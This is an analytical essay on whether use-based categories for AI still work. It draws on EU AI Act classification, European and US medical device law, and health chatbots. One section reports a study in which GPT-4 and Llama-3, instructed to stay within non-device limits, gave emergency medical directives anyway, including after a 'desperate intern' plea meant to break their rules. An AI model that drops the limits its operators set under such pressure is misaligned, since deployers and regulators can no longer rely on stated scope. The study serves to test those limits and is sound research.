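# Do use-based categories of AI systems stay meaningful as general capabilities grow?

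## Use-based categories and the argument that general models undermine them

A use-based category groups AI systems by the task people give them, whatever else the systems may be able to do. Software for ranking job applicants falls into one category and software for reading X-rays into another. Laws, company policies and safety proposals all rely on such categories. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, attaches extra duties to systems for listed sensitive uses such as hiring. Safety researchers distinguish "tool AI", which advises a person, from agents, which act without a person approving each step. People in the creative industries distinguish "utility" AI, used for technical chores, from "generative" AI, used to make the work itself.

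Many of these categories date from when each AI program did one job. A single model can now draft a contract, mark an essay and repair a program, so the category it falls into may depend on how a company describes it, instructs it or connects it to other software. Some legal scholars conclude that sorting by use no longer fits the technology. Others answer that law has always governed the uses of general-purpose things such as knives and electricity. One policy camp wants law to regulate only uses, not the models themselves.

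### Why rules sort products in advance

Product safety law imposes duties before a product goes on sale, whereas courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened. The law has to settle who must run certain tests, write certain warnings and keep certain records. Nobody can yet observe how customers use the product, but the maker's stated purpose exists in writing from the first day, and a regulator can hold the maker to it.

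Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate use-based regulation with geotextiles, the permeable synthetic fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain ground. Manufacturers must meet one European standard if they sell the fabric for roads and another if they sell it for dams. Consumer law relies on purpose too. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony six months after the purchase because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. Most pony buyers could not have cancelled a sale on that ground, but this seller had sold the pony for competitions, which it was too tall to enter.

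The AI Act adopted this approach and divided the duties between two main parties, the provider and the deployer, both defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A software firm that sells a hiring program is a provider, and the company that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

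For the software that lawmakers had in mind, the stated use was also a good guide to what the product could do. COMPAS, a program that American courts and probation services used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, was mainly a statistical regression. A probation officer entered five facts, such as the defendant's age and number of earlier arrests, and got a risk score back. The program could not write a letter or rank job applicants. A CV-screening program of the same period was nearly as confined. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that with traditional machine learning, developers needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task. It cites a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did markedly worse on similar scans from another, so such a model was unlikely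 to be put to an unrelated use such as recruitment.

The draft Act that Boine and Rolnick examined also required only the tests needed for a system's intended purpose. They suggest that a check for bias against protected groups might be enough for a program that sorts CVs.

Even so, a system's stated use never covered everything that could go wrong. A COMPAS score describes how often people with similar records reoffend, but some judges and probation officers took it as a scientific prediction about the person in front of them. They were still using the software within its category, and part of the harm came from how they interpreted the scores.

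### Models, systems and what people do with them

A model is the trained network before anyone builds it into a product. A system is the product, which consists of one or more models together with instructions, an interface, permissions and access to data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

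A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop that lets it act repeatedly. A scaffold lets a model work as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings without someone approving each step.

Capability is what a model or system can be made to do. Intended purpose, under the AI Act, is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Actual use is what people do with the system. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that the provider could have expected, given how people behave and what other systems the product will interact with.

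The Act defines general-purpose AI models by capability rather than by use. A model belongs to this class if it can do many different kinds of task well, however its provider markets it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, describes the Act as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. European lawmakers had therefore conceded by 2024 that stated use was not enough to classify all AI, though how much of the classification can still rest on it remains an open question.

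### The argument step by step

Boine and Rolnick and Gstrein and colleagues supply much of the case against use-based categories. Set out in order, it runs:

1. A use-based category is informative because a product's design limits its uses.
2. In a general model, design no longer limits use.
3. Changing the use costs a sentence of instructions or a new connection.
4. So the category records the provider's description of the system, and not what the system is.

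The opening claim fits COMPAS very well but geotextiles rather badly. Much the same fabric can go under a road or into a dam, but "for dams" is still a useful category because a failing dam does different damage from a failing road. A buyer or regulator can learn from a use-based category both what a product can do and what is at stake where it will be used. Only the first depends on design limiting use, so if the design of general models doesn't limit their use, the category still provides information about the stakes.

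Philosophers of artefacts distinguish the function a designer gave a thing from the function it has in use. A screwdriver is designed to turn screws, but when someone levers open a paint tin with it, its function in use is opening tins. For most objects the two functions stay close because the objects do other jobs badly; a screwdriver, for example, makes a poor chisel. A general model may work as well in an improvised use as in the advertised one, and sometimes it has no designed function at all. Boine and Rolnick give the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020 without an intended purpose, ten months before the European Commission proposed a law built around intended purposes.

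Paid freelance work offers a current measure of how broad AI systems' abilities are, and so of how far design has stopped limiting use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, across 23 categories of work that include product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took its human author 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and input files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, reports 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's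 GPT-6 Astra.

The index leaves out work that requires physical labour, interaction with other people or a long wait for results. Its headline score is an average, so it does not show how evenly the successes were spread across the 23 categories, and Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects. Even so, the score has risen steeply, and a single model achieved all of it. Anthropic offers that model for software engineering, financial analysis, scientific research and hardware design. Someone who first encountered it as a finance product would learn very little from that label about its other uses.

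Design still limits use at the level of the system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to anyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a query, it often goes to a less capable model. Two customers can therefore pay for the same model and get products that will do different things. The claim that design no longer limits use is close to true of the model, but whether it is true of the system depends on what the provider has built around the model and how well it works.

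ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer with questions and hints, illustrates the claim that a general model's use is easy to change. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company built it with custom system instructions, which are text the model receives along with the student's question. Students can switch it on and off during a conversation. The technology site BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reports that OpenAI offered no parental control to lock a student into it, so a student who wanted the answer could switch the mode off and ask for it.

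OpenAI also wrote that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. A user cannot undo training with a click, but may still be able to prompt the model to behave differently. Unlike new instructions, new connections require permission from somebody with authority, and granting it usually leaves a record, though the setup may take only minutes. A recruiter's assistant that fetches applications by itself needs access to the files, and an agent that changes a company's code needs an account with write access. If the user supplies the material by hand, nobody has to grant access and no such record is created. CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical company in which an employee starts screening CVs with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, even though Microsoft's terms forbid using it to filter job applications. The use changes from office help to hiring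 without anyone reprogramming the assistant or connecting it to anything new.

The conclusion that the category records only the provider's description is largely right as an account of capability. The legal definition supports it, since intended purpose comes from documents that the provider writes. But a description can also be a commitment. In the pony example, what the seller had said about competitions decided whether the sale stood, even though it didn't change the animal. Similarly, a provider that sells a system for hiring takes on duties to test it for hiring, while one that rules hiring out gives customers notice that they are responsible if they use it that way, unless the misuse was foreseeable. Stated use can therefore still allocate responsibility after it has stopped describing what the system can do. The weakness is that the provider chooses the wording and has a reason to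 choose whatever carries the fewest duties.

### Knives, computers and electricity

A defender of use-based rules can argue that if such rules cope with older general-purpose tools, generality alone cannot make them unworkable. A kitchen knife can be used to cut bread or stab someone, and legislators have responded by punishing stabbings and restricting who may carry a blade and where. Electricity powers both ventilators and electric fences. A laptop can be used to write a novel or commit fraud, and shops are not expected to find out which the buyer intends.

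The objection defeats any version of the argument that rests on generality alone, but it doesn't account for where the skill comes from. Surgery with a scalpel requires a person who spent years acquiring the skill, and the state can license that person. A computer needs software written for the purpose, and electricity needs an appliance. In each case, people must contribute something besides the general tool to make a particular use possible, and the law can regulate that contribution. A general model supplies much of that contribution itself. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, but a customer needs none of that experience to give one of their briefs to an agent.

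How much general models undermine a use-based category depends on the harm. Discriminating against job applicants takes little skill, only the power to reject them, so a rule about hiring works much as it did before, whatever software the employer runs. Writing an attack on a computer network takes more skill, and the shortage of people who had it gave some protection. A model that supplies this skill to every user, including those whose stated use is homework, removes that protection. Anthropic says it put safeguards on Fable 5.2 because the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough that people could misuse them to cause wide-reaching harm. Its approach still depends partly on use, because an organisation that wants Mythos has to apply and give a legitimate purpose.

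General models are also easier to govern by use than knives in one respect. A knife maker can't see what buyers do with its knives, but a company that runs a model on its own computers handles every request. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Such a company can observe how its model is actually used instead of relying on the intended use. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it can't observe what people do with the copies they download and run themselves.

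### One model sold as three products

Suppose a company licenses one general model and sells it as a homework helper for schools, an assistant for recruiters and a coding agent for software firms. The products differ in what surrounds the model, but they share the same network and everything it learned in training, including its weaknesses. If the model tends to misjudge writing by non-native speakers, it has that tendency both when it comments on a pupil's essay and when it ranks an applicant's cover letter.

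| | Homework helper | Recruiter's assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Give hints and hold back the answer | Rank applicants against the job description | Repair the fault and run the tests |
| Connections | A chat window | Applicant files and e-mail | The firm's code and a command line |
| Who acts on the output | The student | The recruiter | The agent, within its permissions |
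| Who suffers from a mistake | The student | An applicant who may never see the system | The firm and the users of its software |

A teacher who pastes five CVs into the homework helper and asks for a ranking will probably get one, unless the company has built something to prevent it. The helper is then doing a recruiter's work, which its category doesn't indicate. The model could also write a change to a software firm's code, but no request from the teacher would get the helper to make that change, because it has no connection to the code. The three names therefore indicate little about what the model has the skill to do, but they are fairly good guides to what each system can act on, as long as its connections stay as the company set them.

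The bottom row of the table depends on neither skill nor reach. A rejected applicant loses the same job whether the ranking came from a purpose-built program, the recruiter's assistant or a chatbot for schoolchildren. A law based only on the product's name misses the chatbot, while one based on actual use covers all three but requires someone to find out first what that use was.

### Four tests for a category

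A category can fail as a description of skill and still be worth having for another purpose, so a single verdict on use-based categories would hide most of what matters. Four tests separate the things a regulator, a buyer or a safety researcher might want from one:

- Does it show what a system can do? "Reoffending score" did so for COMPAS, while "homework helper" does not for a product with a general model inside.
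- Does it survive cheap changes? "Study aid" does not, if a student can switch the study mode off in the middle of a conversation.
- Can an outsider check it? An auditor can verify that a coding agent has permission to change a firm's code, but will struggle to find out whether an employee pasted CVs into an office assistant.
- Does it track harm? "Hiring" does, because an applicant whom the software wrongly ranks last may lose the job, whatever the provider calls the product.

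## Intended purpose in medical device law, tested on health chatbots

Medical device law has classified products by their stated purpose for decades, and researchers have measured how well chatbots stay within its limits. A company that sells a medical device generally has to show that the device is safe and does what the company claims, but most of those duties do not apply if the same software is not classified as a device. More than 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and neither European nor American regulators treat it as a device.

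### The European rule

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. It excludes wellness and fitness apps.

The law firm Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) describes the leading case. The Dutch company BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, which records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, to researchers studying cognition. A rival, Brain Products, argued in the German courts that ActiveTwo needed certification as a medical device whatever BioSemi intended. The EU Court of Justice disagreed in 2012, ruling that device law doesn't apply if the manufacturer doesn't intend a medical purpose. Hospitals record the same kinds of signal to diagnose patients, so two machines with the same abilities can fall into different legal classes.

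Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* reports one limit on this rule. A product that by its nature can only be meant for medical use counts as a device, however its maker describes it. A general chatbot also drafts letters and repairs code, so this safeguard, the only one against a misleading description, will never apply to it.

In 2017 the Court held that prescribing software that checks a patient's own data for drug interactions or excessive doses is a device "in respect of that function" (quoted in Kemp Little's *Standalone software caught by medical device regulation*). One medical function can therefore bring part of a larger product under device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) explains that the manufacturer must still intend that function to be specifically medical, and that use in a medical setting is not enough.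 EU lawmakers had already written in 2007 that general-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it. At that time such software meant things like spreadsheets, and the doctor had to supply the medical knowledge.

*Diagramm Halbach*, a 2026 judgment, concerned unprinted wristbands for hospital patients. According to the law firm Sidley, the Court considered both the purpose the manufacturer intended and whether the product objectively performs a medical function. Osborne Clarke notes that the stated purpose is only one element of the definition.

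The manufacturer's words still matter, because a product has to meet both conditions, and the function requirement only makes the class smaller. A manufacturer can't turn a plain wristband into a medical device by advertising it as one. Heuking (2026) reports that, according to the German court, makers of similar wristbands had apparently added the EU's conformity mark for medical devices purely as marketing. A chatbot that diagnoses people still fails the intention condition if the company selling it disclaims diagnosis, unless a court finds a medical purpose elsewhere in what the company has published.

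### The American rule and its exclusions

American law also defines a device by what it is "intended for", but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may consider more kinds of evidence of that intention. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that intended use means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from what they write, how the product is designed and how they distribute it, so a disclaimer is only part of the evidence. The FDA adds that developers of foundation models, the general models on which others build products, do not generally intend them as devices. However, a company that builds such a model into a diagnostic product may be making a device.

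Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. In *General Wellness* (2026), guidance dated 6 January, FDA also promises not to examine certain low-risk products whose makers mention disease. Under this policy, the maker of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may claim that a healthy routine can help people live well with anxiety. If the maker claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer covers it, even if the code is identical.

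In some cases, the agency considers what a product does as well as how it is described. It allows wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose to count as wellness products unless their interface or functions include treatment guidance or diagnostic thresholds. These products may suggest seeing a professional, as long as they don't name a disease. That condition would be hard for a general chatbot to meet, because a user who sees an odd reading will ask what it could mean.

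Another exclusion covers decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the agency's reading of it, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text as the FDA reissued it on 29 January. The software escapes device status only if its maker intends all of the following:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
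- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's main relaxation in 2026 concerns software that recommends a single option, which the agency had treated as directing the doctor. It now says it will not enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the agency as softening its position while keeping its overall approach. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can now qualify for this leniency, but one that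 predicts an event in the next 24 hours still cannot, because a doctor may have no time to check its reasoning.

The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients either. The FDA writes that functions that support or give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device, although it may choose not to enforce the rules against some of them. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, described a much lighter policy on television. In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he said companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, provided they don't claim it is medical grade. Becker's Hospital Review reported that he was referring to tools such as Google and ChatGPT. A chatbot that tells a patient which of two illnesses better fits her symptoms both provides information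 and supports a medical decision, so the guidance and the commissioner's remarks imply different rules for it.

### Two models told to stay outside the definition

If the kind of advice software gives determines whether it is a medical device, a developer might try to keep a general model out of that category by giving it instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether this works in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), using 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

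The instructions told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, reviewed by a hospital but not authorised by the FDA because it did not meet the criteria for a device. To keep that status, it could only give information meant to support a health professional, and its advice could not replace or direct the professional's judgement. One example of failure in the instructions was giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially for an urgent decision in a severe acute illness.

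The researchers wrote scenarios for five specialties. In each one they began with a question about preventive care and followed it with an emergency:

- cardiology: a cardiac arrest
- family medicine: sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection
- immunology: anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction
- neurology: an acute stroke
- psychiatry: an opioid overdose

They then added a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do, a simple attempt to get the model to break its rules. They ran every scenario five times on each model, so each overall percentage is based on 25 responses. Finally, they repeated everything with a longer prompt containing 48 examples of device and non-device advice, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

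| Share of responses with device-like advice | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency, then the intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Llama-3's rate for preventive care was zero with the shorter prompt, but in one of five family medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, device-like advice appeared on the screen before a refusal replaced it. The longer prompt eliminated this advice too, but it didn't change the overall rates in emergencies. The plea was mostly unnecessary because both models gave emergency directives without it.

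The failures happened where the legal category and the patient's interests conflict. If someone has stopped breathing after an opioid overdose, a bystander should call an ambulance and give naloxone, the drug that reverses the overdose. Advice to do so is a specific directive in an emergency, so the FDA treats software that gives it as a medical device. The FDA draws the line there because people under time pressure tend to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it. But a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld this first-aid advice.

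Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, including some that only a trained clinician could carry out, such as giving intravenous antibiotics. That judgement seems inconsistent with their own examples, in which Llama-3 recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

The experiment covered only two old models and two ways of writing a prompt, so its percentages do not describe current systems. It also measured what the models wrote, while legal device status depends on what a company intends. It does show that a developer could state a non-device purpose in the FDA's own words, give those words to the model, and still get device-like advice. The emergency answers would remain device-like under the 2026 revision, because the FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device.

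### Custom chatbots with professional titles

OpenAI lets people write their own instructions for ChatGPT and publish the result, called a custom GPT, in an online store. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2024 search of that store that found 1,055 health-related GPTs, used in more than 360,000 conversations. Of these, 624 had a professional title such as therapist, doctor or nurse in their name or description. None of the 1,055 was on the American, European or Australian lists of approved AI devices that the researchers checked.

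One GPT, named "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", accounted for about 55% of all the conversations. Its name combines two professional titles with a disclaimer. Others had no disclaimer, such as "Doctor GPT", whose creator offered "personal health assistance and potential diagnosis".

Chu and colleagues classified the GPTs by their names and descriptions and questioned only the ten most popular, so the survey is evidence of what creators claimed, not of the quality of the advice. They don't argue that every product needs approval, as some only help clinicians write notes. But when a creator openly offers diagnosis, that claim is enough for a law based on stated purpose to apply, and the missing step is enforcement. OpenAI's terms also bar developers from providing tailored medical advice.

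*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examines the advice given by one product, a blood pressure app with an estimated five million downloads and an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4. When users first opened the app, they saw a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice. They could then choose among cartoon doctors with different specialties. In one test, a reviewer reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. The AI Doctor suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise, but never mentioned a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert conclude that, despite the opening notice, the app is a medical device because its maker claimed a medical purpose.

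### ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA published its new guidance. van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026), in *Emerging shadow health systems*, compare it with ordinary ChatGPT:

| | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
| Health data | What the user types, plus saved memory if switched on | The same, plus medical records and health apps if the user connects them |
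| Presentation | General assistant | Separate space for health and wellness |
| Testing | General safety and quality tests | Health tests with criteria informed by physicians |
| Privacy | Standard controls | Isolated space with extra encryption; OpenAI says it does not train models on the chats |
| Legal position | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |

The new product does not add to the model's medical skill, but it lets the system use years of test results that a user would be unlikely to type in. Users also encounter it as a health service, though OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

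If that sentence keeps ChatGPT Health outside Europe's medical device rules, it will probably keep the product out of the AI Act's high-risk class too, because medical AI mostly enters that class by counting as a medical device. OpenAI had not launched the service in the EU, Britain or Switzerland by June 2026. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik take this as a sign that providers expect regulatory difficulties there, though data protection law could also explain it.

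OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. This figure covers all of ChatGPT, so most of the activity that worries critics doesn't depend on a special health product.

*Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (Chua, McMahon and Kos, 2026) collects similar disclaimers from other companies. Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical advice and bars developers from using its models for clinical purposes. Anthropic requires developers of healthcare products to have a qualified professional review the output. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the past twelve months, whichever is greater. Chua and colleagues find it paradoxical that the companies' terms place the assistants outside device law while people use them for the diagnostic questions that device law was meant to cover.

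### Whether health chatbots should count as devices

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that American medical device law already covers ChatGPT Health. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from what the company knows about its customers, as well as from its marketing. OpenAI knows that people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI doesn't build in barriers against diagnosis, that omission is part of the design and so is evidence of intended use.

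The FDA's 2024 paper gives them some support, since it describes generative AI products that analyse a patient's case and give the patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation as devices on which the agency focuses its oversight. But inferring intent from missing barriers goes too far, because by that reasoning the maker of any general tool would intend every use it failed to block. OpenAI's decisions to build connections to medical records and to test the answers against physicians' criteria are better evidence of intent.

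In Europe, where the manufacturer's statements count for more, van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose that the European Commission presume a medical purpose whenever software processes clinical-grade health data and produces personalised health guidance. The company could try to prove otherwise. Alternatively, lawmakers could add such software to the list of products that device law covers even without a medical purpose, or to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

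A presumption of this kind would be easier to check than an intention, because an inspector can see whether a product connects to medical records. It would fit ChatGPT Health well but would be harder to apply to ordinary ChatGPT, where a user can paste in the same blood test results and get the same sort of personal guidance. The presumption would either cover every general chatbot that accepts text or miss much of the use behind the 230 million figure.

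Defenders of light regulation first point to access to care. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) cites Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions for $4 and that the FDA has not tried to stop. On this view, a disclaimer is an honest statement of what a product is for, and adults may decide what to do with information. Makary similarly argued that the market should determine which wearables succeed, even if some are inaccurate. Among critics, van Kolfschooten and Petročnik agree that chatbots can help people who face barriers to care, but object that these people are also the least able to have a wrong answer corrected, because they have no doctor to show it to.

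Whether a health chatbot helps or harms someone depends largely on what they would do without it. False reassurance can delay care for someone who would otherwise see a doctor promptly, but even a mediocre answer may help someone who would otherwise do nothing. Chua and colleagues note that there is no systematic research yet on how consumers use these assistants, so neither side can show how common each case is. Chua and colleagues propose a gradual route into regulation, in which developers would begin with monitored trials of low-risk tasks such as booking appointments and then move on to lighter forms of certification. In return, developers would gain access to patient records and public funding.

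### The problem with certifying a fixed scope

The FDA traditionally authorises a device for a specific use in specific patients, and that scope determines which tests the manufacturer runs. A program that looks for lung cancer in X-rays, for example, can be tested on X-rays with and without lung cancer. If OpenAI accepted that its chatbot was a device and applied for authorisation, it would have no comparable set of cases for testing, because the chatbot will answer any medical question in any wording.

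Users can take even a narrower product outside its intended purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model that a company has adapted for family doctors who suspect lung cancer. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks for signs of cancer. Another asks the system to rule out a lung abscess, and it does so. The software has not changed, but it has become a tool for lung disease in general. European device law requires the manufacturer to define the use first, then estimate the risks of that use, reduce them and monitor what remains. If a user's question can change the use, the later steps start from the wrong description. The paper proposes that manufacturers work backwards, from the likely users, tasks and hazards to a defensible statement of purpose.

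The FDA gave a similar example in 2024. A conventional app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug can be harmless enough for the agency to leave alone. An app with the same purpose but built on a generative model might also recommend a different treatment. The app's maker may also have little control over the underlying model, which its developer can change after testing is complete.

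In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, outlining a possible way to assess such products. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA would grade risk on two scales. One runs from software that only informs, through software that directs a person's action, to software that acts with or without supervision. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Evaluation would resemble doctors' training, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

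This would tie approval less closely to a single narrow task, although the manufacturer would still have to state an intended use for the finished product. The paper is not policy, and the FDA took comments on it until 19 October. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA left open whether a given chatbot function counts as a device, which is the question that matters most to many developers.

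## High-risk uses in the EU AI Act when one system has many uses

The AI Act's test for whether a system is high-risk, like the law on medical devices, starts with what the provider says the product is for. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on data that meets quality criteria, document how it works and show that it conforms to the Act before selling it. Providers of most other systems have none of these duties. Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a company could not keep a product with many uses out of the high-risk class by forbidding sensitive uses in its terms of service while encouraging them in its advertising.

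Suppose an employer asks a general AI office assistant to rank 200 applications for a job. The assistant also drafts letters and summarises meetings, and nobody built it for recruitment. Whether anyone had a duty to test it for ranking people depends on how its provider presented it. If the provider ruled that use out, the answer also depends on whether the employer has taken over the provider's role.

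### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the two routes to high-risk classification in Article 6 of the Act. One covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

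This route depends on what could happen if a component fails, as well as on its stated purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency do not count, but a feature whose malfunction could injure someone does, even if the provider calls it a convenience.

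The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising emotions
- critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity
- education, such as deciding who gets a university place
- employment, such as filtering job applications
- essential services, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness
- law enforcement, such as judging the reliability of evidence
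- migration, asylum and border control, such as helping officials examine visa applications
- justice and democratic processes, such as assisting a court

A system must match one of the specific uses listed within an area. The entry on recruitment covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that evaluate candidates, so ranking 200 applicants falls under it. A chatbot that explains company policies to new employees also concerns employment, but it falls outside this entry because it has no part in choosing them.

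The European Commission classifies some very similar software differently. A program that a jobseeker uses to compare her CV with vacancies and rank the vacancies is outside the recruitment entry if only she sees the results. A program that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers and rank the jobseekers for employers is high-risk. Both need much the same ability to match CVs to jobs, but the agency's program influences which employers hear of a jobseeker, while a jobseeker can ignore her own program's advice. The category is therefore a poor guide to what the software can do, though it closely matches the harm the software could cause.

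The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market. A system intended for hiring is high-risk even if no employer has used it yet. If hiring is not part of the intended purpose, the recruitment entry does not make the system high-risk, and other rules govern what customers later do with it.

### The exemptions and the exception for profiling

A provider can exempt a system from the high-risk class under Article 6(3), even though it has a use on the Annex III list, if the system meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission gives examples of each:

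- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking applicants' professional memberships against an official register.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by pointing out contradictions in a finished assessment.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, for example by auditing anonymised hiring records for bias, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
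- It performs a preparatory task, such as converting CVs to another file format before anyone assesses them.

The provider judges for itself whether a condition for exemption applies. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also requires that an exempt system not materially influence the decision. A program that scores or ranks people goes beyond a procedural task.

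One of the Commission's examples shows how hard it is to separate exempt from high-risk uses of a general assistant. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the post is high-risk, because the choice of qualifications affects who can get the job. These could be two separate products if the software were purpose-built, but a recruiter using a general assistant can move from the exempt task to the high-risk one by leaving the list of qualifications out of the prompt.

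A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. Ranking applicants by how well they would do a job requires a prediction, so the employer's use of the assistant would not be exempt even if it met one of the four conditions. The rule also covers profiling of staff, so a system that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses its exemption if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them.

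A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market and must register the system in an EU database. The European Union kept the registration requirement in the 2026 amendments, but providers no longer have to enter a summary of their grounds for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. They still have to state which condition they rely on, and authorities can ask for the full assessment. An employer that looks up a product can therefore see which condition the provider relies on, but not the provider's reasons for thinking the system meets it.

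The register also omits the products most relevant here, general assistants whose providers maintain that they were never intended for any listed use. It covers systems that have a listed use but qualify for an exemption, so these providers have no exemption to claim and register nothing.

### Products presented as suitable for everything

Since intended purpose comes from the provider's own documents, a provider of recruitment software has to mention recruitment somewhere, but a provider of a general assistant can sell it to recruiters without naming that use. Paragraph 12 of the draft deals with this case. The European Commission would assess such a product as follows:

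1. Read everything the provider has published or agreed about the product, including its contracts, usage policy and sales material.
2. If this material presents the product as broadly applicable, check whether it consistently limits the product's use or excludes high-risk uses.
3. If it does not, treat the listed uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.
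4. Disregard an exclusion in the terms of service if the product's overall presentation, examples or positioning promote the excluded use.

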